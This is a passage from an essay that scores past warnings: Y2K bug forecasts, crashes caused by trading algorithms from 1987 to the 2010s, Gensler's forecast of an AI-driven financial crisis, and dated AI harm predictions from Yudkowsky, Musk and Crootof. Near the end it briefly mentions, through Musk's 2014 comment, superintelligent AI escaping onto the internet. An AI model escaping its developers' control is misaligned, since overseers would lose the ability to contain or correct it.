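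The score also depends on who judges the third outcome. Anderson had thought failures abroad were most likely to affect Cambridge by ending the long rise in share prices, and that rise did end in March 2000. This should not count in his favor, because no one has shown that foreign computer failures caused the fall. A careless judge might still give him credit, which would make his score 0.225.

He also warned that the 5% was "only an order of magnitude", meaning that the risk was low but high enough to justify a contingency plan. Such a rough estimate could mean 2% or 10%. Choosing one over the other would hardly change the score, but it might change the amount worth spending on precautions by a factor of five.

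### What the Cambridge survey found

After the seminar, the University asked every department and college to list its systems, identify the critical ones, and either test them or question the suppliers. The University was a good place to look for the bug because its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges resembled a large and varied group of small businesses. They included offices, kitchens, clinics, particle accelerators and an aerial photography unit.

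The answers came back early in 1999. Most systems were fine, and most of the others only needed someone to reset the date by hand in January. Some, such as a 24-hour heart recorder whose tapes doctors read immediately, would print a wrong date that nobody used. A few were home-made scientific instruments whose failure would inconvenience only the researchers who had built them. Suppliers had provided fixes for all the affected major equipment, including expensive scanners. The University had to replace the rest, mainly radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

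Anderson then asked what would have happened if nobody had noticed the faults in this last group until January. He found a way around every one. If an electronic door system failed, for instance, a locksmith could fit a metal lock in half an hour. The most worrying case was a central accounting system whose replacement was running late, but staff patched the old one. Anderson's own laboratory could also have written its 200 to 300 cheques a month by hand. He reported in a later note that the University spent less than £200,000 in all.

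On 11 December 1999, three weeks before the deadline, he published a much calmer forecast. He wrote that many things might break but few of them would matter much, and that the average small business owner who had done nothing was probably acting rationally. He was also somewhat reassured that little had gone wrong on 1 January and 9 September 1999, two of the dates on which pundits had expected widespread failures.

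The new forecast was better, though it included no probabilities and was still slightly too pessimistic. Anderson would not have been surprised if a well-known British company collapsed, and he thought air transport might be mildly chaotic for a few months. He expected some major industrial plants to fail somewhere in the world.

He wrote that the University would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, but that is partly because manufacturers had already corrected the expensive machines. His survey is good evidence that a typical customer's own efforts achieved little, though it doesn't show that the manufacturers' efforts were unnecessary.

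Few people heard about the revision, which was the better forecast. Newspapers had covered his 1997 and 1998 warnings heavily, but when the University sent his reassuring findings to more than 400 organisations, he got only four radio interviews.

### What did fail

The worst confirmed harm in Britain came from a program that kept running but gave wrong results. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used the PathLAN system to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from 4 January 2000 the program miscalculated ages. Women at high risk received results showing low risk, and staff did not discover the error until 24 May.

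The millennium bug caused an error in Down's syndrome screening for women at nine hospitals. The first press report, The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, put the number affected at 154, and the later inquiry put it at 150, out of about 4,000 tested. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. The results had looked odd, but staff assumed they were seeing a different mixture of women. The inquiry blamed overconfidence after years in which the service had worked well.

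Most other failures were brief. The list below comes from Thomas and the Senate committee, which warned that it could not verify every case.

| Place | What failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, December 1999 | Card machines that looked four working days ahead | Retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales |
| United States | Processing of satellite intelligence, after a faulty repair | No data for two and a half hours, and very little for several days |
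| United States | An electronic transfer of Medicare payments | $50 million arrived a day late |
| Turkey | An oil pumping station | Supplies to Istanbul stopped |
| South Korea | Heating in a block of apartments | About 900 families lost heat |
| Egypt | Three dialysis machines | Staff quickly fixed them |
| Italy | A court computer in Bari | The system erased data from 1999 |
| New York State | A video shop's billing program | A customer got a bill for $91,250, for a rental of 100 years |

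Reports of more serious events should be treated with caution. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, citing a news report that is no longer online. The Senate committee mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants.

The true number of failures was certainly higher than anyone counted, because organisations had no reason to publicise faults they had fixed. The committee noticed that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although news services had reported many there. Conditions at midnight were also unusually favourable. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that operators had shut down a lot of equipment for the night, extra staff were on duty, and, by one account, electricity use was only a third of normal. When some generating equipment failed, other plants easily made up the difference.

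Hidden failures could mean that a prediction of many small faults was correct, but not that Yardeni's or North's was, because nobody could have hidden a depression or the collapse of the power grid.

### Was the prediction self-defeating?

The argument about the cause began within hours. Scientific American's *Y2What?* reported that visitors to survivalist websites complained that they had fallen for hype, while officials replied that they had averted the problem.

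People clearly acted on the warnings, so the open question is whether the disaster would have happened if they hadn't. An investigator can test unrepaired equipment under the predicted conditions, look for failures that should have come before the deadline, and compare people who acted with people who did not. The year 2000 bug is a rare case where all three kinds of evidence exist.

The bug was easy to test for because anyone could set a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant near Detroit in 1997, the security system would not let anybody in or out and the time clocks stopped working. A Swedish utility tried it at a nuclear plant in 1998, and the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas lists other faults that engineers found in time, including one that would have prevented Britain's Rapier missiles from firing at aircraft.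 About a tenth of shop terminals could not handle Visa cards that expired in 2000.

Thomas is right that engineers prevented thousands of failures. He led the Year 2000 services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had an interest in defending the work, but Quiggin also accepts that some repairs were necessary. The tests are much weaker evidence that a disaster was possible. The Swedish reactor responded as a reactor should when its computers fail, and Chrysler could have propped the doors open. Forecasters feared thousands of such failures on the same morning, too many for engineers to fix at once, and nobody could test for that by changing the clock in one building.

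Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, made the strongest claim for the repairs. He said afterwards that the world as people knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped work two years earlier. The Senate committee was more restrained, but it also judged that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary, because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made inaction look too dangerous. That reasoning can justify the spending as insurance even if the danger turned out to be small, but it does not show that the spending prevented a catastrophe.

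Warnings can also cause the harm they predict, and an evaluation of a warning should count this. Anderson described a medical practice with more than 40 insulin-dependent patients that responded to the fear of shortages by increasing many patients' prescriptions from 30 days' supply to 90. If every practice in Britain had done the same, stocks would quickly have run out, even if every computer had worked. This did not happen, though the International Y2K Cooperation Center recorded at least one bank that ran out of cash and closed for a day.

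### A year of early warnings

Quiggin thought people had enough evidence to relax by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during that year, as programs began to handle dates in 2000 and organisations entered their 2000 financial year. That left 65%, or about twice as many, for later. Quiggin argued that since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

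The best estimate of later critical failures is zero, but seeing none in 1999 does not rule out a few. Suppose that *N* critical failures were due and each had a 35% chance of falling in 1999. The chance that none did is 0.65ᴺ, which is 27% for three failures, 7.5% for six and 4.9% for seven. At the usual 95% level, no critical failures in 1999 is therefore compatible with up to six afterwards. A standard approximation gives nearly the same answer. If no failures occurred in 1999, the expected number for that year could still have been as high as 3, which implies an expected 3 × 65/35, or about 5.6, afterwards.

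The calculation doesn't account for the severity of each failure, so six failures could mean six regional banks or six national power grids. But the absence of critical failures in 1999 is very strong evidence against a general collapse. If as few as 20 had been due, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about one in 5,500.

Changing Gartner's figure has little effect on the result. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, remembers it as about 30%, which raises the limit from six failures to eight. The result depends much more on the assumption that critical failures would follow the same timetable as all the others. Gartner's own chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, showed a separate spike of failures in embedded systems at the moment of the date change. Accounting programs can fail early because they process future dates, but a controller that reads only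 the current date will work until midnight on 31 December. The low number of failures in 1999 was therefore little evidence about power stations and factories.

Quiggin argued that competent designers would not have made devices with embedded chips depend on the correct date, because such a device would stop whenever somebody changed its battery and the clock reset. The aluminium plant shows that some designers did. But tests near the end of 1999 supported his argument, finding far fewer faulty chips than analysts had expected.

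Repairs also complicate the evidence. By 1999 programmers had been correcting financial systems for years, and had good reason to start with those that would fail first, so most of this work was done before the quiet year. The lack of trouble that year gave governments a good reason to stop pressing small firms in the second half of 1999, as Quiggin wanted, but it could not show that the banks had wasted their money in 1996.

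### Italy, schools and small firms

Quiggin's best evidence came after the deadline, from people who had ignored the warnings. Italy's official Year 2000 committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was, but the country had no serious disruption. Many schools and small businesses in several countries did nothing to prepare, and had few or no problems when they reopened in January. Quiggin argued that these places should have suffered badly if the warnings had been right and only repairs had prevented disaster.

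The Senate committee admitted that the small number of problems abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about other countries' computers, underestimated how much work those countries did in the last two months of 1999, and overlooked the influence of multinational companies. It also thought that late starters' emergency plans, such as switching to manual operation, had worked better than expected.

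Umpleby gives some support to the point about multinationals. When Italy's coordinator finally asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him the work was already done. International companies that depended on the utilities had apparently been helping them for some time, and nobody had told the government. So a government's inactivity was a poor measure of how much repair work the country's engineers had done.

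The International Data Corporation estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on the bug in 1999. Thomas reports this as $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Telephone lines served as a rough substitute for the number of computers. The true gap was probably wider, because American firms had done much of their work before 1999. Even so, Italy spent too much to be an example of a country that did nothing. Bulgaria, at $2 on the Cooperation Center's index, comes closer, but it depended much less on computers.

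Late starters also benefited from patches and knowledge that others had paid for. Early estimates put repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code, but automatic tools eventually cut the cost to a few cents. The first engineers to look for faulty chips had to search whole power stations, while later ones could look up the affected models. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power and water networks, so a correction from one of them could help customers worldwide.

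Quiggin gave two answers to the argument that late starters could copy others' fixes. First, if they could, then the official advice that every organisation must check every device was wrong. Second, if copying was so cheap, Australia should have done it too, instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. The first answer is convincing, but the second works for Australia and not for everyone, because somebody had to write the patches before anybody could copy them.

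The experience of small firms is harder to explain by patches alone. The Senate committee reports that finance, personnel or production systems malfunctioned at more than 15% of small businesses in France. If that figure is roughly right, hundreds of thousands of firms entered 2000 with real faults, with little effect on the French economy. In a passage that Quiggin quotes, the President's Council pointed out that over 70% of companies in surveys had already had such glitches before the date change, almost always without the public knowing. The Council offered this to explain why so few firms reported problems, but it also supports Quiggin's view that most firms could wait for a program to fail and then fix it.

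Unprepared countries did not suffer the predicted disasters, which American and British officials had taken seriously enough to issue travel warnings. The comparison between countries also makes it very likely that much of the late spending by schools, small firms and offices bought little protection. Quiggin blames this excess spending on institutional incentives.

Comparing Italy with the United States cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Italy benefited greatly from repairs in the United States, so it was not an untreated control group. The comparison measures the effect of one country doing less than others, but gives little evidence about the effect of every country doing less.

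The countries that did least about the bug provide little evidence about the systems that mattered most. Schools and small shops usually ran standard software, which the supplier could correct for every customer at once. Large banks and government departments had millions of lines of code that they had written or heavily modified themselves, and no outsider could patch it for them. Almost all of them repaired their code. To find out what those repairs prevented, we would need a large bank that had left its old code alone, and these countries provide no clear example.

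## Crashes caused by trading algorithms, 1987 to 2026

People who warned about automated trading were often more worried about programs that worked as intended than about code that might malfunction, like the old code banks repaired before 2000. A rule that is sensible for one investor can crash a market if thousands follow it at once.

The standard precedent is the crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of American shares fell about 20% in a day. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy for limiting losses in which they used a computer model to decide when to hold fewer shares as prices fell and more as they rose. When prices fell, portfolio insurers usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows the index, because this was cheaper than selling the shares themselves (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

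Suppose that whenever prices fall by 1%, programs sell enough to push them down by a further *f*%. That fall triggers another of *f*²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *f*)% if *f* is less than 1. If *f* is 0.5, a 1% fall becomes a 2% fall. If *f* is 0.9, it becomes a 10% fall. If *f* is 1 or more, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or somebody stops the trading. Because *f* rises both when more money follows this selling rule and when frightened buyers withdraw, a market can seem stable for years and become unstable in an afternoon.

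### Black Monday

A second kind of program, index arbitrage, spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange. Traders using it buy whichever is cheaper, the futures or the shares in the index, and sell the other. When portfolio insurers pushed futures down, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. The lower share prices then produced more sell recommendations from the insurers' models.

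The index had already fallen by more than 9% in the week before the crash, so portfolio insurers had a backlog of selling to do on Monday, and some institutions tried to sell before them. By 10 a.m., shares worth 30% of the index had not started trading because there were far more sellers than buyers. The published index was partly based on old prices, and reports of completed trades came more than an hour late. Portfolio insurers made about 40% of the day's futures sales, excluding those by market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell.

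Regulators disagreed about how much portfolio insurance mattered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, thought it had concentrated the selling and scared off buyers. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange called it one of many sources of selling, and the acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said that trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. Trading the next day offers some evidence that the stock and futures markets were linked. New York shares rebounded when the Chicago exchanges suspended trading around noon, and fell again when futures reopened an hour later.

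Phelan, the chairman of the New York exchange, thought prices had simply been too high. But in *October 1987, A Retrospective* (2007), he also recalls that some corporations "literally had to unplug their computers to stop selling".

On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' concern that in a falling market portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The critics were right about the mechanism but gave no date. Phelan's staff had noticed the growth of portfolio insurance as early as 1985, but an investor who sold everything then would have done badly, because the S&P 500 ended that year at about 211 and was still at about 225 at the close on Black Monday.

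### Warnings before May 2010

By 2009 programs could send thousands of orders a second. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites an estimate that algorithms' share of American stock trading rose from 30% in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. Paul Wilmott, who taught mathematical finance, compared this high-frequency trading with portfolio insurance in a New York Times article of July 2009. The Reformed Broker's *Paul Wilmott on High Frequency Trading* (2009) identifies the article as "Hurrying Into the Next Panic" and quotes his doubts about the standard replies he got from the industry.

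The New Republic's *Is High Frequency Trading Really So Bad?* argued that one failed algorithm does not make all algorithms dangerous, any more than the first failed aeroplane made flying suicidal. The objection is fair, because high-frequency trading includes many strategies, most of them unrelated to portfolio insurance. But Wilmott was worried about crowding, which can happen with any popular strategy.

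MIT Technology Review's *Trading Shares in Milliseconds* (2009) collected more warnings that December. Bernard Donefer, a former head of electronic trading at Fidelity, expected a smaller and much faster version of the 1987 crash. John Jacobs of Lime Brokerage had written to the SEC about brokers who let clients trade without checking that they could pay. He warned that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 1,000 shares at $20, would make $2.4 billion of unintended trades in two minutes. Jacobs had a commercial interest because his firm sold order checks, but his arithmetic is correct.

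| Warning | What might happen | Date | Size | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmott, 2009 | Small price changes snowball because programs are too fast or too alike | None | None | None |
| Donefer, 2009 | A faster repeat of 1987 | None | Smaller than the 22% fall of 1987 | None |
| Jacobs, 2009 | Unchecked orders bankrupt one firm after another | None | "Catastrophic economic damage" | None |
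| Chicago Fed, March 2010 | Program errors cause faster and larger losses than before | None | Larger than earlier errors | None |

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for any of these predictions. Donefer came closest to a testable prediction because he at least gave an upper limit on the size.

The reassurances were equally vague. The Economist's *Rise of the machines* (2009) described high-frequency traders as "essential providers of liquidity", meaning they made it easy for others to buy and sell. Manoj Narang, who ran a high-frequency fund, told MIT Technology Review that such traders restored order to disorderly markets.

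### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day when, at 2:32 p.m., a program began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts for the fund manager Waddell & Reed. It aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC explained how this turned into a crash:

1. High-frequency traders and other firms bought the first contracts. High-frequency traders rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell as well.
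2. They sold largely to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for one period of about 15 seconds, in which they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Because the fund's program set its pace by trading volume, this activity made it sell faster.
3. Other buyers withdrew. Orders to buy the futures shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, about 1% of the earlier amount.
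4. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges, as in 1987.

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that most of the fall took four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points, and the main indexes fell to lows 9% to 10% below their opening levels. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover almost at once, and by 3 p.m. most shares had regained much of their loss.

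The prices of some individual shares moved far more erratically. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Many market makers had stopped trading, so orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be accepted. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

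Donefer's warning held up best. The crash was less than half the size of Black Monday and took minutes instead of a day. Wilmott was right that falls could snowball, although according to regulators, an ordinary fund manager's large order triggered this one and high-frequency traders made it worse. Narang's reassurance held up poorly, since high-frequency traders absorbed almost none of the selling in the worst seconds.

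### The dispute over the cause

In 2015 American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would think prices were about to move. Aldrich and colleagues tested the idea with a record of futures orders accurate to a thousandth of a second. They found an unusual mass of sell orders at prices well away from the market, which fits what Sarao allegedly did. But on the days they studied, such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that a nervous market and the Waddell & Reed program were enough to explain the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish whether the spoofing contributed to the crash.

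They also questioned whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust their data, and returned when they knew which prices were old. Or the delays may only have been a symptom of frantic trading. The researchers called this finding preliminary, but it makes it less certain that the pause worked.

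They added that the market may have been so fragile that any of millions of actions could have started the fall. If so, a forecaster could have estimated the chance of a flash crash in a given year but could not have predicted the day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Jacobs and the Chicago Fed had mostly worried about a simpler failure, in which one firm's program goes wrong. According to the Chicago Fed, a firm became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee with no responsibility for algorithms switched one on, and the firm took 47 minutes to notice.

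On 1 August 2012 something similar happened to Knight Capital, a large American broker. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to 2005, when Knight moved some code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. The move broke an old function that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in the same system incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the broken function. It could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

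In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares, ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, a Knight system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Regulators had listened to the warnings but failed to prevent the accident. In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against this kind of error, and Knight was the first firm it punished under the rule, with a fine of $12 million. Jacobs was roughly right about how large the unwanted positions could become, but wrong about the bankruptcies that might follow. Investors rescued Knight within days, a rival acquired it the next year, and no other firm failed as a result.

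### Predictions of something worse

Officials and academics thought a later crash might be more serious. In 2011 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued that high-frequency trading was making markets less stable. The British government's Foresight programme commissioned a series of papers on the subject. *Crashes and high frequency trading* gave a "largely positive answer" to the question of whether such trading can lead to crashes, and suggested that it might speed up bubbles and crashes that would have happened anyway. *Brave new world* predicted that the most dramatic effects over the next decade would be in trading too fast for humans to react. This prediction gives a period but can't be scored because it doesn't describe an event.

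Foresight's final report, published in October 2012, found no direct evidence that fast computer trading had made markets more volatile. It did warn that feedback loops could cause serious instability in some circumstances.

Several short disruptions followed.

| Date | Market | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2014 | US government bonds | The ten-year yield fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, all within 12 minutes |
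| 24 August 2015 | US shares | The Dow fell almost 1,100 points soon after opening, then recovered about half of that by the close |
| 7 October 2016 | Sterling | The pound fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and quickly regained much of it |
| 2 May 2022 | European shares | A Citigroup trader's typing error led to $1.4 billion of unintended sales, and Swedish shares briefly fell about 8% |

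All four fit the warnings about speed and missing buyers, but none started a financial crisis. Algorithms were not the only cause. In August 2015, for example, investors were already selling because of bad news from China.

Circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large fall, may have helped keep the disruptions short. The New York and Chicago exchanges adopted them after 1987, and Phelan thought they had worked extremely well. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010 because the Dow never fell by the 10% then required. Two weeks later the SEC's chairman described plans to pause trading in any single share whose price moved too far, and regulators later lowered the threshold for the whole market to 7%.

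Trading halts can also do harm. During the 1987 crash the SEC's chairman mentioned a possible temporary halt, and traders reportedly sold faster because they feared being locked in. On 24 August 2015 exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made it hard to value funds that held those shares.

Firms also need their own safeguards. FindKnowDo's *Chicago Fed Letter* lists several that might have reduced recent losses, including a "kill switch" and a limit on how many orders a firm can send in a given time. But the Chicago Fed (2012) noted that brokers compete on speed and may loosen their checks to win customers. If these rules prevented a larger crash, the warnings helped prevent what they predicted, as with the Year 2000 bug. The evidence is much weaker here, because nobody has compared similar markets with and without the rules.

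### "Nearly unavoidable"

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, made the prediction with the clearest deadline. In a Financial Times interview published on 15 October 2023, he called an AI-driven financial crisis within ten years "nearly unavoidable" unless regulators acted quickly (Today in the Markets' *Gary Gensler urges regulators to tame AI risks to financial stability* reproduces the text). The prediction is open until October 2033. SiliconANGLE's *SEC chair Gary Gensler warns unregulated AI could lead to financial crisis* (2023) reports that he thought the crisis could come as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s.

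Gensler feared a modern version of the crowding of 1987. If many firms rely on the same AI model or data source, they may all make the same mistake at once. He imagined investigators finding afterwards that everyone had depended on "either one data aggregator or one model", perhaps in the mortgage market or part of the stock market. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, he said this is hard to regulate because most rules apply to individual banks, funds and brokers, while the danger comes from what they have in common.

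Critics replied that such risks have existed for decades, according to the Financial Times' *How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis*. American Action Forum's *Financial Stability and AI* called the prediction "a bit much". History gives the critics some support. The United States had about three banking crises in the century before Gensler spoke, beginning around 1930, in the 1980s and in 2007. That puts the chance of a banking crisis from any cause at about 3% a year, or 26% over ten years. If "nearly unavoidable" means 90%, Gensler put the chance of a crisis caused by AI alone at more than three times that 26%.

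The absence of a crisis in the three years since October 2023 is weak evidence against the prediction. A 90% chance of a crisis within ten years implies a chance of about 21% each year, and at that rate the chance of no crisis in the first three years was 50%.

The prediction could be difficult to score in 2033 because Gensler did not define a crisis, and investigators may disagree about what caused one, as they did about the crashes of 1987 and 2010. If investors lost heavily on shares in AI companies and several banks failed, many people would call that an AI-driven crisis, even though shared models had not caused it.

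His condition is also unclear. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he was seeking support for a rule his agency had proposed. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after he had left office, so someone judging the prediction later could reasonably decide that the swift intervention never happened. But the rule mainly concerned conflicts of interest between financial firms and their customers, and would have done little to stop firms from using the same model.

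Later official warnings have been more cautious. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. That October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. Neither gave a date or a probability for a crisis.

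### How much damage lasted

In almost every case here, the people who warned about trading algorithms understood the mechanism and avoided dates. Only Gensler gave a deadline. There is less evidence that they exaggerated the lasting damage. Donefer, Wilmott and the Chicago Fed did not predict lasting damage to the economy, and Jacobs raised the possibility but called it a "potential".

Kiplinger described the effect of the May 2010 Flash Crash on ordinary investors' confidence as "long-lasting and devastating", drawing on Themis Trading, a brokerage that had criticised high-frequency trading since 2008. Many of those investors had also lost money in the financial crisis less than two years earlier, so it is hard to say how much of their distrust came from the Flash Crash.

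The amount of borrowed money involved is a better predictor of lasting damage. Watson, a political economist at the University of Warwick, contrasts the Flash Crash, which did not spread beyond the stock market, with the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The fund could not get out of its trades and threatened to spread huge losses to other firms, so the New York Fed organised a private rescue.

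Black Monday could have gone the same way as the hedge fund. Traders had to put up about ten times the usual amount of extra cash to cover their losses, and many had to borrow it from banks that were nervous about lending. The Federal Reserve promised to supply money and called the big New York banks to keep them lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion on 20 October, compared with a more normal level of between $200 million and $400 million. The economy's continued growth the next year is therefore poor evidence that a crash of that size is harmless without such help.

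Gensler's mortgage market example therefore deserves more attention than his stock market example. An exchange can cancel absurd share trades the same evening, but if banks use a faulty model to approve mortgages for several years, the bad loans will still be there when someone finds the error.

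## AI harm predicted for dates up to the end of 2024

Gensler's deadline for an AI-driven financial crisis is 2033. Other people expected harm from AI or related technologies sooner, and many of their deadlines had passed by the end of 2024. Most of those who forecast an event by a given date were wrong. Others wrote only about what could happen, and such warnings can't be scored. For example, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI, warned in Scientific American that systems like ChatGPT "could create an avalanche of misinformation".

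### Nanotechnology before AI

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wanted to build a machine smarter than people as quickly as possible. He feared that somebody would first develop nanotechnology, tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom, and that armies would use it for weapons. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. It added that recent breakthroughs might have moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. If nobody intervened, his projection ended "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

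He gave other dates in a 1999 mailing-list post, *Major Technologies*. He thought humanity would most probably die either from "grey goo", in which nanomachines consume the Earth, or from a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology. He wrote that "it should all be over by: 2025, 2005 min, 2040 max", but "over" included a good ending in which AI arrived first. He also called nanotechnology a wild card that might never be played.

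Only Yudkowsky's forecast for the technology is precise enough to score. It was conditional on no smarter-than-human AI arriving first, and by 2020 neither that AI nor the nanomachines had arrived. He gave the nanomachines a probability of at least 95%, so his Brier score is at least 0.90. The rest of his argument is untested because nobody has built the weapons. He reasoned in a follow-up post that nanoweapons would be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons and better for a first strike, so deterrence would fail, and he may have been right about that.

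In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, treated this failure as evidence about Yudkowsky's later view that AI is almost certain to kill everyone. He argued that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. In comments after publication, Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the first examples that came to mind and had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve. He stood by the nanotechnology example, which he described as a belief that the technology was likely to kill everyone within a decade.

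Yudkowsky's original claim was slightly weaker than that. He gave even odds that the technology would exist by about 2010, thought most people would probably be casualties in a war, and saw a "significant probability" that the war would kill everyone. Those estimates imply that the chance of extinction by 2010 was well below 50%. For 2020, the difference hardly matters, because he was almost sure that the technology would exist by then and expected war to follow quickly.

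Yudkowsky had answered this kind of criticism six months before Garfinkel published it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he accepted that his forecast of "nanowar, before 2015" was wrong. He thought it unreasonable to hold his 19-year-old self to later standards, since almost nobody in 1999 attached probability distributions to such forecasts. But he had done so himself in *The Plan to Singularity*, at least for the date of the technology. His better argument was that being plainly wrong let him notice his mistake, while someone who hides equally bad reasoning behind a very wide range of dates may never notice theirs.

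One commenter told Garfinkel that a mixed record comes with doing original work, because people who make no big claims have no failures to list. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker's probabilities aren't necessarily reliable. These positions are compatible. People deciding whether to take a danger seriously at all can learn a lot from an original thinker with a poor record, but the failed forecast should matter to anyone who needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

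### "10 years at most"

In November 2014 Elon Musk posted a comment about the speed of progress in AI on the website Edge. He wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", and added "10 years at most". He soon deleted the comment, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next*, reported on 16 November that Musk had posted the comment publicly by accident. His deadlines were therefore November 2019 and November 2024.

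Musk gave no probability and did not say what would happen. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, an online discussion that preserved his words, one person pointed out that "seriously dangerous" could mean anything from the 2010 Flash Crash to the end of the world. Another would have counted mass unrest after bots eliminated a tenth of all jobs. Musk may have meant only that AI would become capable of great harm within ten years, not that the harm would occur, in which case a decade without such harm would not prove him wrong. The headline of Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* removed that ambiguity by saying that killer robots would be here within five years.

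The rest of Musk's comment narrows the meaning somewhat. He said he was not talking about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and he mentioned companies trying to stop "digital superintelligences" from escaping onto the internet. This excludes cases like the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Nothing like an escaped superintelligence had caused a disaster by November 2024, so on the most natural reading the prediction failed at both deadlines.

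Musk's critics did not necessarily forecast better. Reese replied in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019* that AI like that in films was at least a century away. Given the progress since then, that estimate looks much too long.

### A cocktail on a deepfake

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet other experts a Manhattan cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. A deepfake is a video, made with machine-learning software, that shows someone doing or saying something they never did or said. Under the terms, which Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes from WIRED, the video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

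No known video met the terms, so Crootof lost. A fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed released that April had enough views, with more than 4.8 million by September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). But BuzzFeed made it as a warning about deepfakes and revealed the trick in the video itself. Several other videos met only some of the conditions.

| Video | What fits the wager | What does not |
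|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, April 2018 | Machine learning, millions of views | The makers revealed the trick, and it targeted no election |
| Donald Trump, published by a Belgian party in 2018 | Machine learning, a political message | It promoted a climate petition, and his mouth was visibly smudged |
| Nancy Pelosi, 2019 | More than 2 million views in a day | Crude editing without machine learning, and after the deadline |
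| Manoj Tiwari, Delhi, 2020 | Machine learning, an election, a reported audience of 15 million | His own party made it, and after the deadline |

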